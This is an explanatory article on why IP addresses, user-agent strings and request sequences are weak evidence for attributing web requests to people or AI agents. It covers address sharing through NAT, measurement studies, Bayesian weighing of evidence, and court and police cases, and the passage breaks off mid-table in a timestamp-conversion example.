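# Limits of IP addresses, user-agent strings and request sequences as evidence of who or what made a request

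## What a server can record about a request

A web server is a program that receives requests over the internet and answers them with pages, images or other data. Most servers keep a log with one line for each request. The line usually holds the time, the IP address the request came from (the number that tells the network where to send the reply), and the user-agent string, a short text the requesting software sends to identify itself. Several lines treated as one visit form a request sequence, which shows what the visitor requested, in what order and how fast.

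People use these records to work out who or what visited a site. Police trace suspects through IP addresses, and site owners block unwanted crawlers by name. More recently, site owners and researchers have used the same records to argue that a visit came from an AI agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it act over many steps, for example by fetching pages. A claim that a particular piece of software, company or person was behind a request is called an attribution. Engineers designed the records for delivering data and finding faults. The records are weak evidence for attributions, but they have some weight, and simple arithmetic can show how much.

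### One request and its log line

Suppose a program asks a small town's web server for a report on the town's water supply. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, RFC 9110), the standard for web requests and responses, defines a "client" as a program that opens a connection to a server and sends requests over it. The client has to open the connection before it can ask for the report, and for much web traffic it uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to do so.

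Opening a TCP connection takes three messages. The client sends a starting number, and the server replies with its own starting number, sent to the source address given in the first message. The client must then acknowledge the server's number. In an example from the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, one side opens with 100, the other answers with 300, and the first side must return 301. Anyone can put a false source address on the first message, but the reply then goes to that address, and the sender never sees the number it must acknowledge.

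A sender could try to guess it. Gont and Bellovin (2012), in *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks*, describe how this once worked. Many systems raised their starting number by a fixed amount every second and by another fixed amount for each new connection, so an attacker who opened one honest connection could predict the number for the next. The remedy they specify computes the number as

ISN = M + F(local address, local port, remote address, remote port, secret key)

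where ISN is the initial sequence number, M is a timer that advances every four microseconds, and F is a function that outsiders cannot compute without the key. The number has 32 bits, which makes about 4.3 billion possible values. Someone who can read the traffic between the two machines can still see the number and impersonate the address. Apart from that case, a completed connection shows that the server's replies reached whoever was using the address at that moment, and this is the firmest fact about the sender that the log has to offer. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, replaces TCP with a transport called QUIC, and iroh's *Address validation tokens*, a post on a software company's blog, describes a similar assurance from QUIC's opening exchange.

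With the connection open, the client sends its request, the server returns the report, and the log gains a line:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [10/Mar/2026:14:02:11 +0000] "GET /water/report-2025.html HTTP/1.1" 200 18452 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 ..."
```

The line is invented. Its address comes from a block that *IPv4 Examples* (Arkko, 2010) lists as reserved for documentation, so no machine on the public internet should be using it. The line uses the Combined Log Format, and *Log Files*, a page in the Apache web server's manual, explains each field.

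A server can record the IP address a request came from, but Apache warns that this is "not necessarily the address of the machine at which the user is sitting", because a proxy, a machine that forwards requests for others, leaves its own address in the log. Fielding and colleagues draw a chain with three such intermediaries between client and server, in which the request crosses four separate connections and the server takes part only in the last. Some clients choose their proxy, but a company firewall or a public access point can also redirect traffic through one that the client didn't choose. The website may also have its own gateway, in which case the log shows the gateway's address unless the site's owner has arranged for it to pass on the client's. Even without proxies or gateways, many households or companies may share one address.

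The two hyphens after the address mark missing information. The first replaces a user name supplied by the client's own machine. Apache calls this name highly unreliable and advises almost never using it outside tightly controlled internal networks. The second replaces a login name, which is missing because the page, a public report on water, doesn't require a password through HTTP's own login system.

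The time, request line, status code and size describe events at the server. They show that at 14:02:11 the server received a request for this file, that the request succeeded (code 200) and that the file it returned had 18,452 bytes, but not that anyone read it. Fielding and colleagues point out that many clients run in the background and save all or part of what they fetch for later inspection, and that no person need be present when the request goes out. Their examples of clients include billboard screens, bathroom scales and light bulbs.

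The client controls the contents of the last two fields. One is the Referer (the standard keeps an old misspelling), which gives the page where the client found the link. It is missing here. The user may have typed the address or opened a bookmark, a privacy setting or proxy may have removed the field, or the request may have been automated, so the missing Referer is little evidence for any one of these explanations.

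The other is the user-agent string. The standard defines it as a list of product names, each with an optional version number and comments, and gives its uses as tracing compatibility problems, tailoring pages to the limits of particular software, and counting browsers. The protocol does not check whether the string is accurate. The standard discourages developers from using the names of other products, but the practice is common. In the invented line, for example, a Chrome browser sends the names Mozilla and Safari along with its own. When one client masquerades as another, Fielding and colleagues tell the server to assume that the user wants the pages meant for the software named. This rule is sensible for serving pages but does not help identify the client.

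Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to many websites, reports that AI agents often send Chrome's user-agent string, partly because they have no clear way to identify themselves as semi-automated browsers. The string may be accurate, since many agents control a real copy of Chrome. Cloudflare's example of a string that accurately identifies a bot names Chrome first and then the bot. A string that names only Chrome could therefore come from a person using Chrome, an agent controlling Chrome, or a script that copied the string (spoofing).

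The Combined Log Format also omits the port number at the client's end of the connection. When many customers share an address, this number can help their internet provider tell them apart, but a site owner cannot recover it later if the server did not record it. Durand (2011), in *Internet-Facing Server Logging*, recommends that servers record the client's port, together with the transport protocol and a time accurate to the second from a traceable clock. Site owners who follow this advice have a much better chance of later matching a log line to a provider's records.

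### From single lines to a request sequence

HTTP is stateless, meaning a server can interpret each request without reference to any other. The log likewise records each request separately, and someone has to decide which requests belong to the same visit.

Suppose a server's log has five requests from 203.0.113.7, all with the same Chrome user-agent string. Three arrived within four seconds just after 14:02, and two more at 14:41. An analyst who ends a visit after thirty minutes without a request will count two visits. One who allows an hour will count a single visit, and might describe it as a person reading. If two office workers behind one proxy made the requests, both descriptions are wrong. Conversely, a client that sends successive requests through different addresses will look like several visitors to anyone who groups requests by address.

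Requests that arrive on the same connection may come from different clients, because a proxy can reuse one connection for several clients. The HTTP standard forbids a server to assume that two requests on one connection come from the same client, unless the connection is secured and specific to that client. Cookies, small pieces of data that the server sends and the client returns with later requests, are a better way to group requests by client, but many simple scripts discard them.

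The recorded sequence may also be incomplete. A cache, which stores earlier responses, can sit in the client or anywhere along the chain to the server. When it holds a usable copy of a page, it answers the request itself, and the server records nothing. Site owners also filter their own logs, for example by leaving out requests for robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for crawlers. An analyst cannot tell from such a log whether a visitor requested that file.

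A statement such as "the visitor fetched forty pages in order, two seconds apart" relies on a rule for grouping requests and assumes that the log is complete. An analyst needs to state both before drawing a conclusion from the pattern.

### Five questions behind one attribution

The statement "Company X's AI visited the site" combines answers to at least four of the five questions below, and the log provides much better evidence for some of these answers than for others.

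1. **Which connection carried the request?** A log with addresses, ports and accurate times answers this well.
2. **Which software sent it?** The user-agent string offers a name, and the request sequence may fit some programs better than others.
3. **Which operator ran the software?** The operator is the company or person that runs the client. The address bears on this when an operator is known to use it.
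4. **Which instructor set the task?** The instructor is the person or organisation whose task the client is carrying out. An ordinary log line has no field for this.
5. **For what reasons did the requests go out?** There is no field for this either, and the designers left it out on purpose. Fielding and colleagues note that a server does not need to know a client's purpose, and that the standard cannot define what happens behind the interface.

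For AI agents, the second, third and fourth questions are especially easy to confuse, because a language model only takes in and produces text and sends no web requests itself. In a product that can look things up, the model produces a short command in an agreed format, such as an instruction to fetch a certain page. Ordinary software around the model reads the command, sends the request, and adds the page's text to the model's next input. This software often runs on a different machine from the model, sometimes in another company's data centre, and it determines the IP address and user-agent string that the server sees. It may also retry after an error, load a page's images or reuse a stored copy without a new command from the model, so the request sequence depends partly on the software too.

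The line in the town's log might record a request from a commercial assistant that an engineer at a water company asked to compare local reports. Suppose the assistant's maker rents its language model from a second company and runs its browsers on a third company's machines. The address leads to the third company. The operator is the assistant's maker, the instructor is the engineer or her employer, and the company that built the model appears nowhere in the line. Or the same engineer might have opened the report herself in Chrome, through a privacy service that rents machines in the same data centre. The address and the user-agent string could be identical in both cases.

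One model may serve hundreds of products, and one product may have millions of users. A product may also switch to another company's model without any change in the requests it sends. Attributing a visit to a company is therefore unclear unless the claim specifies whether the company trained the model, wrote the surrounding software, ran that software, or set the task. A company may have done all four, as when a laboratory tests its own agent, or it may have only trained the model and know nothing of the visit.

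Cloudflare uses a simpler scheme, with a user who wants something done, an agent that does it and an "origin", the website that holds the page. Chrome on a laptop and OpenAI's Operator, a product that drives a browser for its users, both count as agents. The scheme suits Cloudflare's aim, which is to let senders identify their traffic with cryptographic signatures. But it has no separate category for the model or the operator, and people who attribute AI traffic often confuse those two. Cloudflare does describe the related problem that one IP address may serve several products of the same company, or several companies that rent the same hosting.

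### How much a record should count

Two quantities are enough to weigh a record. The base rate is how common a kind of client is before anyone looks at the record in question. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the record is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(record, if explanation A is true) ÷ P(record, if explanation B is true)

A rule of probability known as Bayes' theorem connects them. In its odds form it reads

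posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds after accounting for the record. Odds of 1 to 4 equal a probability of one in five.

In an example with invented numbers, a site receives 10,000 visits in a month, and 2% of them come from a certain AI agent. The prior odds that a visit came from the agent are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The server records a visit that has a Chrome user-agent string, fetches several pages within seconds and loads no images. Suppose 90% of the agent's visits and 6% of all other visits fit this pattern. Some of those other matching visits come from scripts, and some come from people with unusual settings. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.06 = 15, so the posterior odds are 15 to 49, a probability of about 23%. The pattern fits 180 of the agent's visits and 588 others, which gives the same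 probability.

Although the record is fifteen times more probable under the agent than under the alternatives, the agent is still the less likely explanation by about three to one. On a site where the agent makes up 20% of visits, the same record would give odds of 15 to 4 in the agent's favor, or a probability of 79%. Only the base rate, the agent's share of visits, differs between the two cases. Site owners seldom know it because they cannot identify the visits they would need to count.

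Reports about web traffic often say that a record is "consistent with" a client, which means only that the client could well have produced it. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often other clients would produce the same record. In the example, a successful request for a public page is consistent with the agent, but other visitors are just as likely to produce one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the request is almost no evidence either way. A record can even be consistent with a client and count against it. If 30% of the agent's visits begin at the home page but 60% of other visits do, a visit that begins there has a likelihood ratio of one half and lowers the odds that it came from the agent. To say that a record is "more probable under" a client, an analyst has to name the alternatives and estimate how often they would leave the same record. Even a record that is more probable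 under a client may not make that client the probable source, as the 23% shows.

Several records can provide stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is safe only when the records are independent under each explanation. Suppose 80% of the agent's visits come from cloud data centres and only 4% of other visits do, so that a data-centre address alone has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying that by the earlier ratio of 15 gives posterior odds of 300 to 49, or a probability of 86%. But the other visits that fetch pages quickly and skip the images come mostly from scripts, which also tend to run in data centres. If 40% of those 588 visits come from data centres, while the agent's share stays at 80%, the address only doubles the odds, to 30 to 49, or a probability of 38%.

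## Measurements of how many parties share an IP address

The address 203.0.113.7 in the invented log line is good evidence about a visitor only if few parties could have sent a request from it. Some addresses serve one household, while others serve thousands of people, many of whom can use the address at the same time. The number also changes over time and with users' habits. A user can move among many addresses. An address can also be reassigned, so two visits from it a month apart may come from different people.

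### How one address serves many customers

IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. The organisation that distributes them to regional registries allocated its last blocks on 3 February 2011. *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (Ford, Boucadair and colleagues, 2011) describes the problems that would arise as internet providers put several customers behind each address.

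Parties usually share an IP address through network address translation (NAT), which most homes use. The home router has one public address, and the phones and laptops behind it have private addresses that work only inside the house. With carrier-grade NAT, a provider shares one public address among many customers. Ford and colleagues point out that a home router's address leads to a single subscriber's account, while an address behind carrier-grade NAT leads to the accounts of many unrelated subscribers.

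*A Multi-perspective Analysis of Carrier-Grade NAT Deployment* (Richter, Wohlfart and colleagues, 2016) describes how carrier-grade NAT translates addresses. A customer's request reaches the provider's equipment from a private address and a port, a number that distinguishes this connection from the customer's others. The equipment picks a free port on a public address and records the pairing in a table. It then replaces the private address and port with the public ones and sends the request on. When the server replies to the public address and port, the equipment looks up the pairing, restores the private ones and delivers the reply.

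In this invented table, a provider has reserved a block of 512 public ports for each customer:

| Private address and port | Public address and port | Ports reserved for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| 100.64.0.11, port 51000 | 203.0.113.7, port 1100 | 1024–1535 |
| 100.64.0.12, port 51000 | 203.0.113.7, port 1790 | 1536–2047 |
| 100.64.0.13, port 49812 | 203.0.113.7, port 2301 | 2048–2559 |
| … | … | … |
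| 100.64.0.136, port 50233 | 203.0.113.7, port 65200 | 65024–65535 |

Two of these customers happened to use the same private port, 51000, and only the public port distinguishes their connections. A customer with a home router has two layers of translation, and each layer replaces the source address, so the server receives neither the household's private address nor the laptop's.

The number of ports limits how many customers fit behind one address. A port number has 16 bits, which gives 65,536 values, and providers usually keep the lowest 1,024 out of use. That leaves 64,512. Divided into blocks of 512, they serve 126 customers:

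(65,536 − 1,024) ÷ 512 = 126

A limit of 512 is among the strictest that operators have reported. Richter and colleagues surveyed 75 providers in late 2015 and found practices ranging from one public address per customer to a cap of 512 sessions per customer. Some providers had as many as 20 subscribers for every address they owned. Ford and colleagues expected a long-established provider to need to put fewer than ten customers on each address, and a new one perhaps a thousand. A thousand customers sharing an address would have about 64 ports each on average. A provider can support that many only by assigning ports on demand, which works because most people use few ports at once.

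### What it takes to find the customer again

The town's server recorded the address and the time but no port. If the provider uses the blocks in the table, it can only say that the request came from one of 126 customers, each equally likely without other evidence. The user-agent string is unlikely to narrow this down, since providers don't normally record which browsers their customers use.

A provider can use the port to identify which customer behind a shared address a complaint concerns. *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (Donley, Grundemann and colleagues, 2014) describes an example with 14 customers behind one address. Each customer has a fixed range of 4,032 ports, and heavy users can get more from a spare pool. If a complaint is about port 2001, the provider can calculate, without a log, that it concerns the customer who has ports 1024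 to 5055. If it is about port 58204, which is in the spare pool, the provider has to check its log of temporary allocations.

Donley and colleagues proposed fixed ranges because logging every connection produces too much data. They cite reports from American operators of about 33,000 connections per household per day. At 150 bytes per log entry, that is roughly 5 megabytes per customer per day, or 150 terabytes a month for a provider with a million customers. Logging only the allocation of each block greatly reduces the volume.

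The logged time must also be accurate, because a port can be reassigned to another customer within seconds. Durand and colleagues explain that some carrier-grade NAT equipment reuses a port almost immediately, while some waits several minutes. A server cannot tell which kind a request came through. Suppose one customer gives up port 40000 at 14:02:09 and another gets it at 14:02:10. If the server's clock runs three seconds fast, a request that the first customer sent at 14:02:08 is logged at 14:02:11, and the provider identifies the second customer. Durand and colleagues also prefer times in UTC, the world's reference time, because the local time zone can be lost when a report is passed on. If a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers, does the logging, they want it to record the same details.

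Many site owners have not followed this advice. Seven years later, O'Reilly (2018) wrote in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations* that servers did not routinely log the client's port, which was making it increasingly difficult for police to identify suspects.

A provider can partly make up for a port missing from a server's log by recording the address of every server its customers contact. If only one of the 126 customers connected to the town's server at 14:02, the provider can identify that customer. Ford and colleagues consider this inferior to having the server log the port, because several customers may contact a popular server at nearly the same time.

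Sharing among websites weakens the method further. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that, as of February 2025, only 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org had an address to themselves. Fifty addresses served 55% of the domains, and one address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served nearly ten million. A provider's record that a customer contacted that address doesn't show which of those sites the customer visited.

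If neither side has the necessary record, Ford and colleagues write, the provider would have to disclose every subscriber with an active session at the time. They also expected address sharing to cause problems for people who were not under investigation. A server that blocks an address after several failed logins also locks out customers who share the address but have never tried to log in. A spam list that includes one sender's address restricts mail from everyone who shares it. Location services place a customer wherever the translation equipment appears to be, very often in another city.

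### Measurements of shared addresses

The provider's equipment works invisibly, so researchers have had to detect it indirectly. Richter and colleagues used two methods. The first relied on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose clients keep lists of one another's addresses. Some clients behind carrier-grade NAT treat a neighbour's private address as public and pass it on, so a crawler that collects the lists finds addresses that should have stayed inside the provider's network. The second used Netalyzr, a diagnostic tool that volunteers ran on their own connections, which let the researchers look for address translation from inside the network.

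Together the methods covered more than 60% of the networks that connect end users to the internet. Richter and colleagues estimated that 17 to 18% of all such networks, and more than 90% of mobile ones, had carrier-grade NAT. They designed the methods to miss cases rather than report false ones, so the figures are lower bounds for 2016. Because the figures are shares of networks, a small rural provider counts as much as a national one. Most surveyed providers that had carrier-grade NAT used it for only some of their customers, so an address from such a network may still belong to a single household.

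Habib and colleagues studied individual IP addresses in a random 0.1% sample of the requests that reached Cloudflare's network on 26 February 2025. After Cloudflare's detection system removed bots, the sample covered about 195.8 million client addresses in 198 countries. The busiest 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests. The sample contained two or more different user-agent strings for 44% of addresses, and more than 7,000 for one address.

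These counts are a proxy for the number of users, which outsiders can't see. They can be too high, because one person with a phone and a laptop produces two user-agent strings from one home, or too low, because two people with the same version of the same browser produce only one. Sampling one request in a thousand also misses users, since someone who visits a few pages will usually not appear in the sample. The 44% therefore overstates sharing in some homes and understates it elsewhere. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the number of strings at an address relates to the number of people.

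The differences between countries are large. In Zimbabwe, 5% of addresses sent 83% of the requests, against 57% in the United States. In Syria, only 26% of addresses showed more than one user-agent string. Habib and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the differences, and none explained them:

- **One dominant provider.** A single address sent 84% of the requests from Seychelles, which fits this explanation. But in Syria and Cuba one provider carries nearly all the traffic, and requests there are spread unusually evenly over addresses.
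- **Mobile networks.** Countries with less desktop traffic had user-agent strings more concentrated on few addresses (a correlation of −0.42), but the share of mobile traffic itself showed no significant relationship.
- **Scarcity.** The number of addresses per person was only weakly correlated with the concentration of requests (0.19) or of user-agent strings (−0.15).

Habib and colleagues suspect that the number of people sharing an address depends heavily on choices by individual providers. If so, an analyst cannot estimate that number from the country alone.

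In *One IP address, many users*, a post that Cloudflare published in October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed tried to detect whether individual IP addresses were shared. They first needed addresses whose status they knew. More than 9,000 measurement devices around the world traced the path from their own connection to their own public address, and a private address on that path from the range reserved for carrier-grade NAT showed that such equipment was in use. Giotsas and Fayed also used the names that providers register for their addresses, some of which contain "cgnat". For virtual private networks (VPNs), services that send customers' traffic out through their own addresses, they consulted public directories and bought subscriptions to see which addresses they received.

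The training set contained more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and close to 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. A machine-learning model classified addresses into these three groups using a day's traffic from each address and its neighbours. The variety of clients and destinations mattered more than the amount of traffic, because one scanning program can send as many requests as many users do, but its requests are much more uniform. The model classified 98% of the addresses held back for testing correctly.

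That accuracy applies to addresses like those in the training set. Providers that label their equipment openly may differ from those that don't. About one-sixth of the training set was carrier-grade NAT. Where the true share is much lower, a larger fraction of the addresses the model flags will be false alarms. Most of the model's known errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it misclassified as carrier-grade NAT because ordinary broadband customers used neighbouring addresses.

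Giotsas and Fayed then checked how websites treat the addresses that the model flagged. On average, Cloudflare's bot detection labelled 7% of requests from these addresses as automated, against 13.1% from other addresses. But websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often, probably because many people's ordinary requests add up to a volume that looks automated. Cloudflare gives the example of an apartment building whose residents open the same site at about the same time through one address.

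The two Cloudflare studies differ on whether sharing is related to address scarcity. Giotsas and Fayed found that the share of a country's addresses with carrier-grade NAT was consistent with its number of users per address, whereas Habib and colleagues found little connection between addresses per person and how unevenly traffic falls across addresses. Both results may hold, since the studies measured different things. The studies are not independent, because both rely on Cloudflare's traffic and Fayed, a Cloudflare employee, is an author of both. Habib and colleagues also disclose that Cloudflare has suffered from address-based blocking. The 2016 study, which used different data and methods, also found extensive sharing.

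### VPNs, relays, residential proxies and rented machines

People also share addresses on purpose. A company's VPN may send all its employees out through one address. Commercial VPNs and privacy relays such as Apple's Private Relay may do the same for strangers, hiding each customer's own address from the sites they visit. Tor, a volunteer network, passes traffic through several machines and publishes the addresses where traffic leaves it. A site owner can therefore recognise a request as Tor traffic but cannot use the address to trace it to a user.

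A VPN customer can also switch addresses at will, and carrier-grade NAT can change a customer's address without the customer choosing to. Richter and colleagues describe NAT equipment with a pool of public addresses. Some equipment always gives a customer the same address, while some may use a different one for the customer's next connection. In the second case, a single visit to the town's website could appear in the log under two or three addresses.

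Residential proxies send a customer's requests through other people's home connections, which makes attribution even harder. The server logs a real household's address, and the internet provider's records correctly name the subscriber, but the proxy customer made the request. The household may also be browsing from that address in the same minute. Police who search the subscriber's home can find someone who knows nothing about the request.

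Residential proxies are also hard to count. A researcher who subscribes to a proxy service sees only the exit addresses it provides, and each may be a proxy for an hour and an ordinary home connection for the rest of the day. Giotsas and Fayed grouped VPNs and proxies together, so their count of 180,000 addresses shows that such services are widespread but not how many of the addresses are home connections. A count of addresses also does not show how many customers use each one.

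Cloud companies rent out machines, often for short periods, and can give a returned address to the next customer. Habib and colleagues write that the largest of these companies already allocate and reuse addresses flexibly. They measured this for websites, not for outgoing requests. From 2020 until October 2023, a single Google address held more than 43 million unused domains, which then moved to an Amazon address. An analyst who looked up the Google address a year later would have learned little about its earlier use.

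A request from a cloud address needs the same caution, because the customer who rented the machine may have left since. If an operator publishes a list of its addresses, that list can identify it. Otherwise a cloud address identifies only the cloud provider, as with the Microsoft Azure addresses behind a set of wiki edits in 2026.

IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, has enough addresses for every device to have its own, but they don't give each device a lasting identity. According to Habib and colleagues, operating systems by default replace a device's IPv6 address daily to protect privacy, and VPNs and Tor let users share IPv6 addresses as they do IPv4 ones.

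### Addresses that stay with their users

Despite the evidence above, an IP address works well for recognising many home users. Over 111 days in the summer of 2019, Mishra, Laperdrix and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Count Me Out*, followed volunteers who had installed a browser extension that reported their public address every four hours. After excluding everyone who took part for less than 60 days, the researchers had 2,230 users (strictly, browser installations) and 34,488 distinct addresses.

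Of these users, 87% kept at least one address for more than a month, 70% kept one for more than two months, and 6% kept one for all 111 days. But addresses stayed with a user for only 9.3 days on average, and 77% lasted less than a week. The way people use laptops explains both results. Someone who works at home and visits a new café every few days collects a dozen short-lived addresses and one long-lived home address that can identify the laptop for months.

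A home address is often stable even where the provider doesn't promise a permanent one. The provider assigns the address for a fixed term, which the router can renew before it ends, so a router that stays switched on may keep the same address indefinitely. The average time a home keeps an address ranges from about four hours in Indonesia to 97 days in Turkey. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier findings that some providers in Germany and France changed their customers' addresses every day.

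Mishra and colleagues counted a user as having "kept" an address from the user's first report of it to the last, whatever happened in between. A laptop that was at the same office on 1 June and on 1 September counts as having kept the office's address for three months, even if it spent most of the summer elsewhere. This is a sensible measure for recognising a returning visitor, but it doesn't show that nobody else had the address in the meantime.

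The sample also favours stable addresses in some ways. It had no mobile phones, whose networks nearly all use carrier-grade NAT, and the 60-day rule removed people who came and went. Most addresses were from Europe and North America. The volunteers came from a website about online tracking, so they may have used VPNs more than most people do, which would make their addresses less stable.

Mishra and colleagues review older studies showing how quickly addresses can pass between users. Xie and colleagues (2007) found in Hotmail logins that more than 30% of dynamic addresses served more than one user within one to three days. Maier and colleagues (2009) found that one broadband provider assigned half its addresses to a customer at least twice in 24 hours. Conditions have changed since, but an analyst who finds the same address in two logs still needs to know how long that provider's customers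 usually keep an address.

The 2019 findings and the 2025 measurements are compatible. Only one user-agent string appeared at 56% of the addresses in Habib and colleagues' sample, and many of those addresses may belong to homes of the kind Mishra and colleagues studied. Some addresses identify a household for months, while others are shared by thousands of people, and an investigator can't tell from a log line which kind of address it contains.

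### Linking two visits without a name

An IP address can link two visits even when nobody knows who made them. The likelihood ratio for that link compares how often a returning visitor would have the same address with how often a different visitor would.

In a hypothetical town, 12,600 households use one provider, and a household that returns to a site after a week has the same public address half the time. If every household has its own address, the probability that a particular other household has the first household's old address is about 1 in 25,000, since the address must first be reassigned. The likelihood ratio for a matching address as evidence of the same household is then about 12,600. If the provider instead puts 126 households behind each of 100 addresses, a different household picked at random has the same address about 1% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.50 ÷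 0.01 = 50.

Suppose an analyst puts the odds that two visits came from the same household at 1 to 50 before comparing their IP addresses. If households have separate addresses, a match raises the odds to 252 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If households share addresses, a match raises the odds only to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

Several addresses together are much stronger evidence of who made a request than one address. Mishra and colleagues compared the long-lived addresses of every pair of users, almost 2.5 million pairs, and found that 99.97% of the pairs had no address in common. About 93% of users had a unique set of addresses. In 44 pairs the two sets were identical, and browser details showed that each pair was one person using two browsers. For 58 users, the address changed every morning and evening but stayed the same at weekends, a pattern that fits travel between home and work.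 Mishra and colleagues also report that Yen and colleagues used only the address and the user-agent string to recognise 80% of users who had deleted their cookies.

Linking these connections did not require anyone's name. Because the link is between connections, a person's browser and a script running on another computer in the same home would match just as well as two visits by the same person. To identify the subscriber behind an address, an investigator needs the provider's records, and the subscriber may be a family, an office or a hotel.

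### From many addresses to one request

No survey can establish how many people could have used 203.0.113.7 at 14:02:11. The published percentages can mislead even as a starting estimate, because most of them count addresses, while a log contains requests. The busiest 5% of addresses send more than half of all requests, and busy addresses probably tend to have more users, so heavily shared addresses should account for a larger share of requests than of addresses. The finding that 44% of addresses have two or more user-agent strings may well understate the chance that a single line in a site owner's log came from a shared address.

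Better estimates have to use information about the particular address. A site owner may learn that it belongs to a mobile network, where addresses are usually shared, or may see hundreds of different user-agent strings from it in a day. Either finding weakens a claim that two requests from the address came from the same visitor. The absence of these signs is less informative, because a small site may receive only one request a month from an address with a thousand users.

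The surveys are least useful for estimating how likely it is that an AI agent sent the request. An analyst would need the base rate of agents at a shared address, which these studies did not set out to measure. Habib and colleagues removed the traffic that Cloudflare classed as automated before counting, so their figures describe address sharing among the remaining visitors. Those visitors may include agents that drive an ordinary browser, which would be counted as human Chrome users.

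## Court and police cases that turned on an IP address

Courts and police often have to identify the person behind a connection, sometimes starting with only an IP address. Film companies have sued subscribers, and police have searched subscribers' homes, because an internet provider's records matched the subscribers to an IP address. Two American appeals courts have considered how much such a match proves, and a British watchdog has investigated cases in which police identified the wrong subscriber.

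### The subscriber who ran a care home

Cobbler Nevada, which owned the copyright in the film *The Cobbler*, traced illegal copies on BitTorrent to an IP address in Portland, Oregon. The company sued the address's unknown holder and subpoenaed records from the internet provider, Comcast. Those records listed Thomas Gonzales as the holder.

Gonzales ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the internet connection. According to Judge McKeown (2018), in *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Thomas Gonzales*, Cobbler Nevada's lawyer telephoned Gonzales, learned about the home, and concluded that Gonzales didn't appear to live there regularly or to be the likely infringer. Gonzales would not name the residents or staff without a court order. When the company later questioned him under oath, he did not know who had copied the film, but said he had tried to find out and had told everyone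 to stop. The company still named him as the only defendant.

In Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales, a film company sued an internet subscriber for copyright infringement traced to his IP address. Its complaint alleged that he was the subscriber and that he had not responded to notices about copying on his connection, more than 400 of them by the company's count. The trial court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed in August 2018. A complaint must give facts from which a court could reasonably infer that the defendant is liable, and the Ninth Circuit held that being the registered subscriber, "standing alone", does not support that inference. Judge McKeown explained that a person can open an account without ever using the connection, and that many devices can use one address.

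The court described the facts as "merely consistent with" liability, a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court decision. The likelihood ratio gives the same result, because Comcast would have named Gonzales whether he or a resident had copied the film. The subscriber record was therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The company also argued that Gonzales was liable for failing to police his connection. The court rejected this too, partly because such a duty would require ordinary subscribers to monitor family members, roommates and any neighbour who used their unsecured Wi-Fi. The company had to pay $17,222.40 of Gonzales's legal fees, in part because it had sued him after its own lawyer concluded that he was not the likely infringer.

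### A request for the subscriber's name

Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, brought a similar case in Washington, D.C. Its investigators recorded one address distributing its films on 22 occasions over about a year. The company used geolocation, which estimates where an address is in use, to choose the court, then asked permission to subpoena Comcast for the subscriber's name. It needed permission because federal rules normally bar each side from demanding evidence until the two have conferred, which Strike 3 could not do without identifying the defendant.

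The trial judge refused to allow the subpoena, reasoning that a relative or roommate might have copied the films and that a false accusation involving pornography could do serious harm. The D.C. Circuit reversed his decision in July 2020. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe*, Judge Rao (2020) wrote for the court that the 22 recorded acts pointed to someone with long and continuous access to the address, and that it was "at least plausible" that this was the subscriber. The court also held that neither the films' content nor the company's many other lawsuits justified refusing the subpoena.

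Rao accepts that someone else may have been responsible. If Comcast's records led to a coffee shop, a library or a home like the one Gonzales ran, Strike 3 would probably need more facts to continue. The company's lawyer told the court it would immediately drop a case against a public facility.

The two decisions are compatible because the cases had reached different stages. Cobbler Nevada had already received the subscriber's name and questioned him, and what it learned made it less likely that he was the infringer. Strike 3 was still asking for a name. An IP address can justify asking a provider who the subscriber is, even if it doesn't prove that the subscriber infringed.

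The decisions leave some doubt about whether naming the subscriber is enough in an ordinary household. The Ninth Circuit's wording suggests that a complaint needs more there too, while the D.C. Circuit was willing to draw an inference from repeated use. Suppose the subscriber and three other adults share a house and, before any other evidence, each is equally likely to have copied the films. Twenty-two acts of copying over a year make a weekend guest an unlikely culprit, but they are equally probable whether the subscriber or a housemate was responsible, so the subscriber's probability stays at about 25%.

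That could still be enough for a complaint, since a judge must allow a plausible claim to proceed even when proof seems improbable, but not for a civil trial, where the plaintiff has to show that its claim is more likely true than false.

Strike 3 was still making such requests in 2025. In one case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it sought a subpoena to identify the defendant and "investigate Defendant's role in the infringement". The court cited the 2020 decision when setting out the law.

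### When police get the wrong subscriber

Both American cases rested on the assumption that Comcast would name the right subscriber. In the UK, the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO), then the watchdog for official access to phone and internet records, examined cases in which police were given the wrong one. Police normally copy an address and a time from a website's records, convert the time if necessary, and send both to the provider, which returns a name and postal address. Mistakes occurred at every stage of this process.

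In a fraud case described in IOCCO's *Half-yearly report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2015), an investigator had to convert an American timestamp to Greenwich Mean Time (GMT):

| Step | Correct result | Investigator's result |
|---|---|---|
| Original record, in Pacific time | 2/7/2014, 3:13:46 PM | 2/7/2014, 3:13:46 PM |
| Put the day before the month | 7/2/2014 | 7/2/2014 |
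| Change to the 24-hour clock | 15:13:46 | 03:13:46 |
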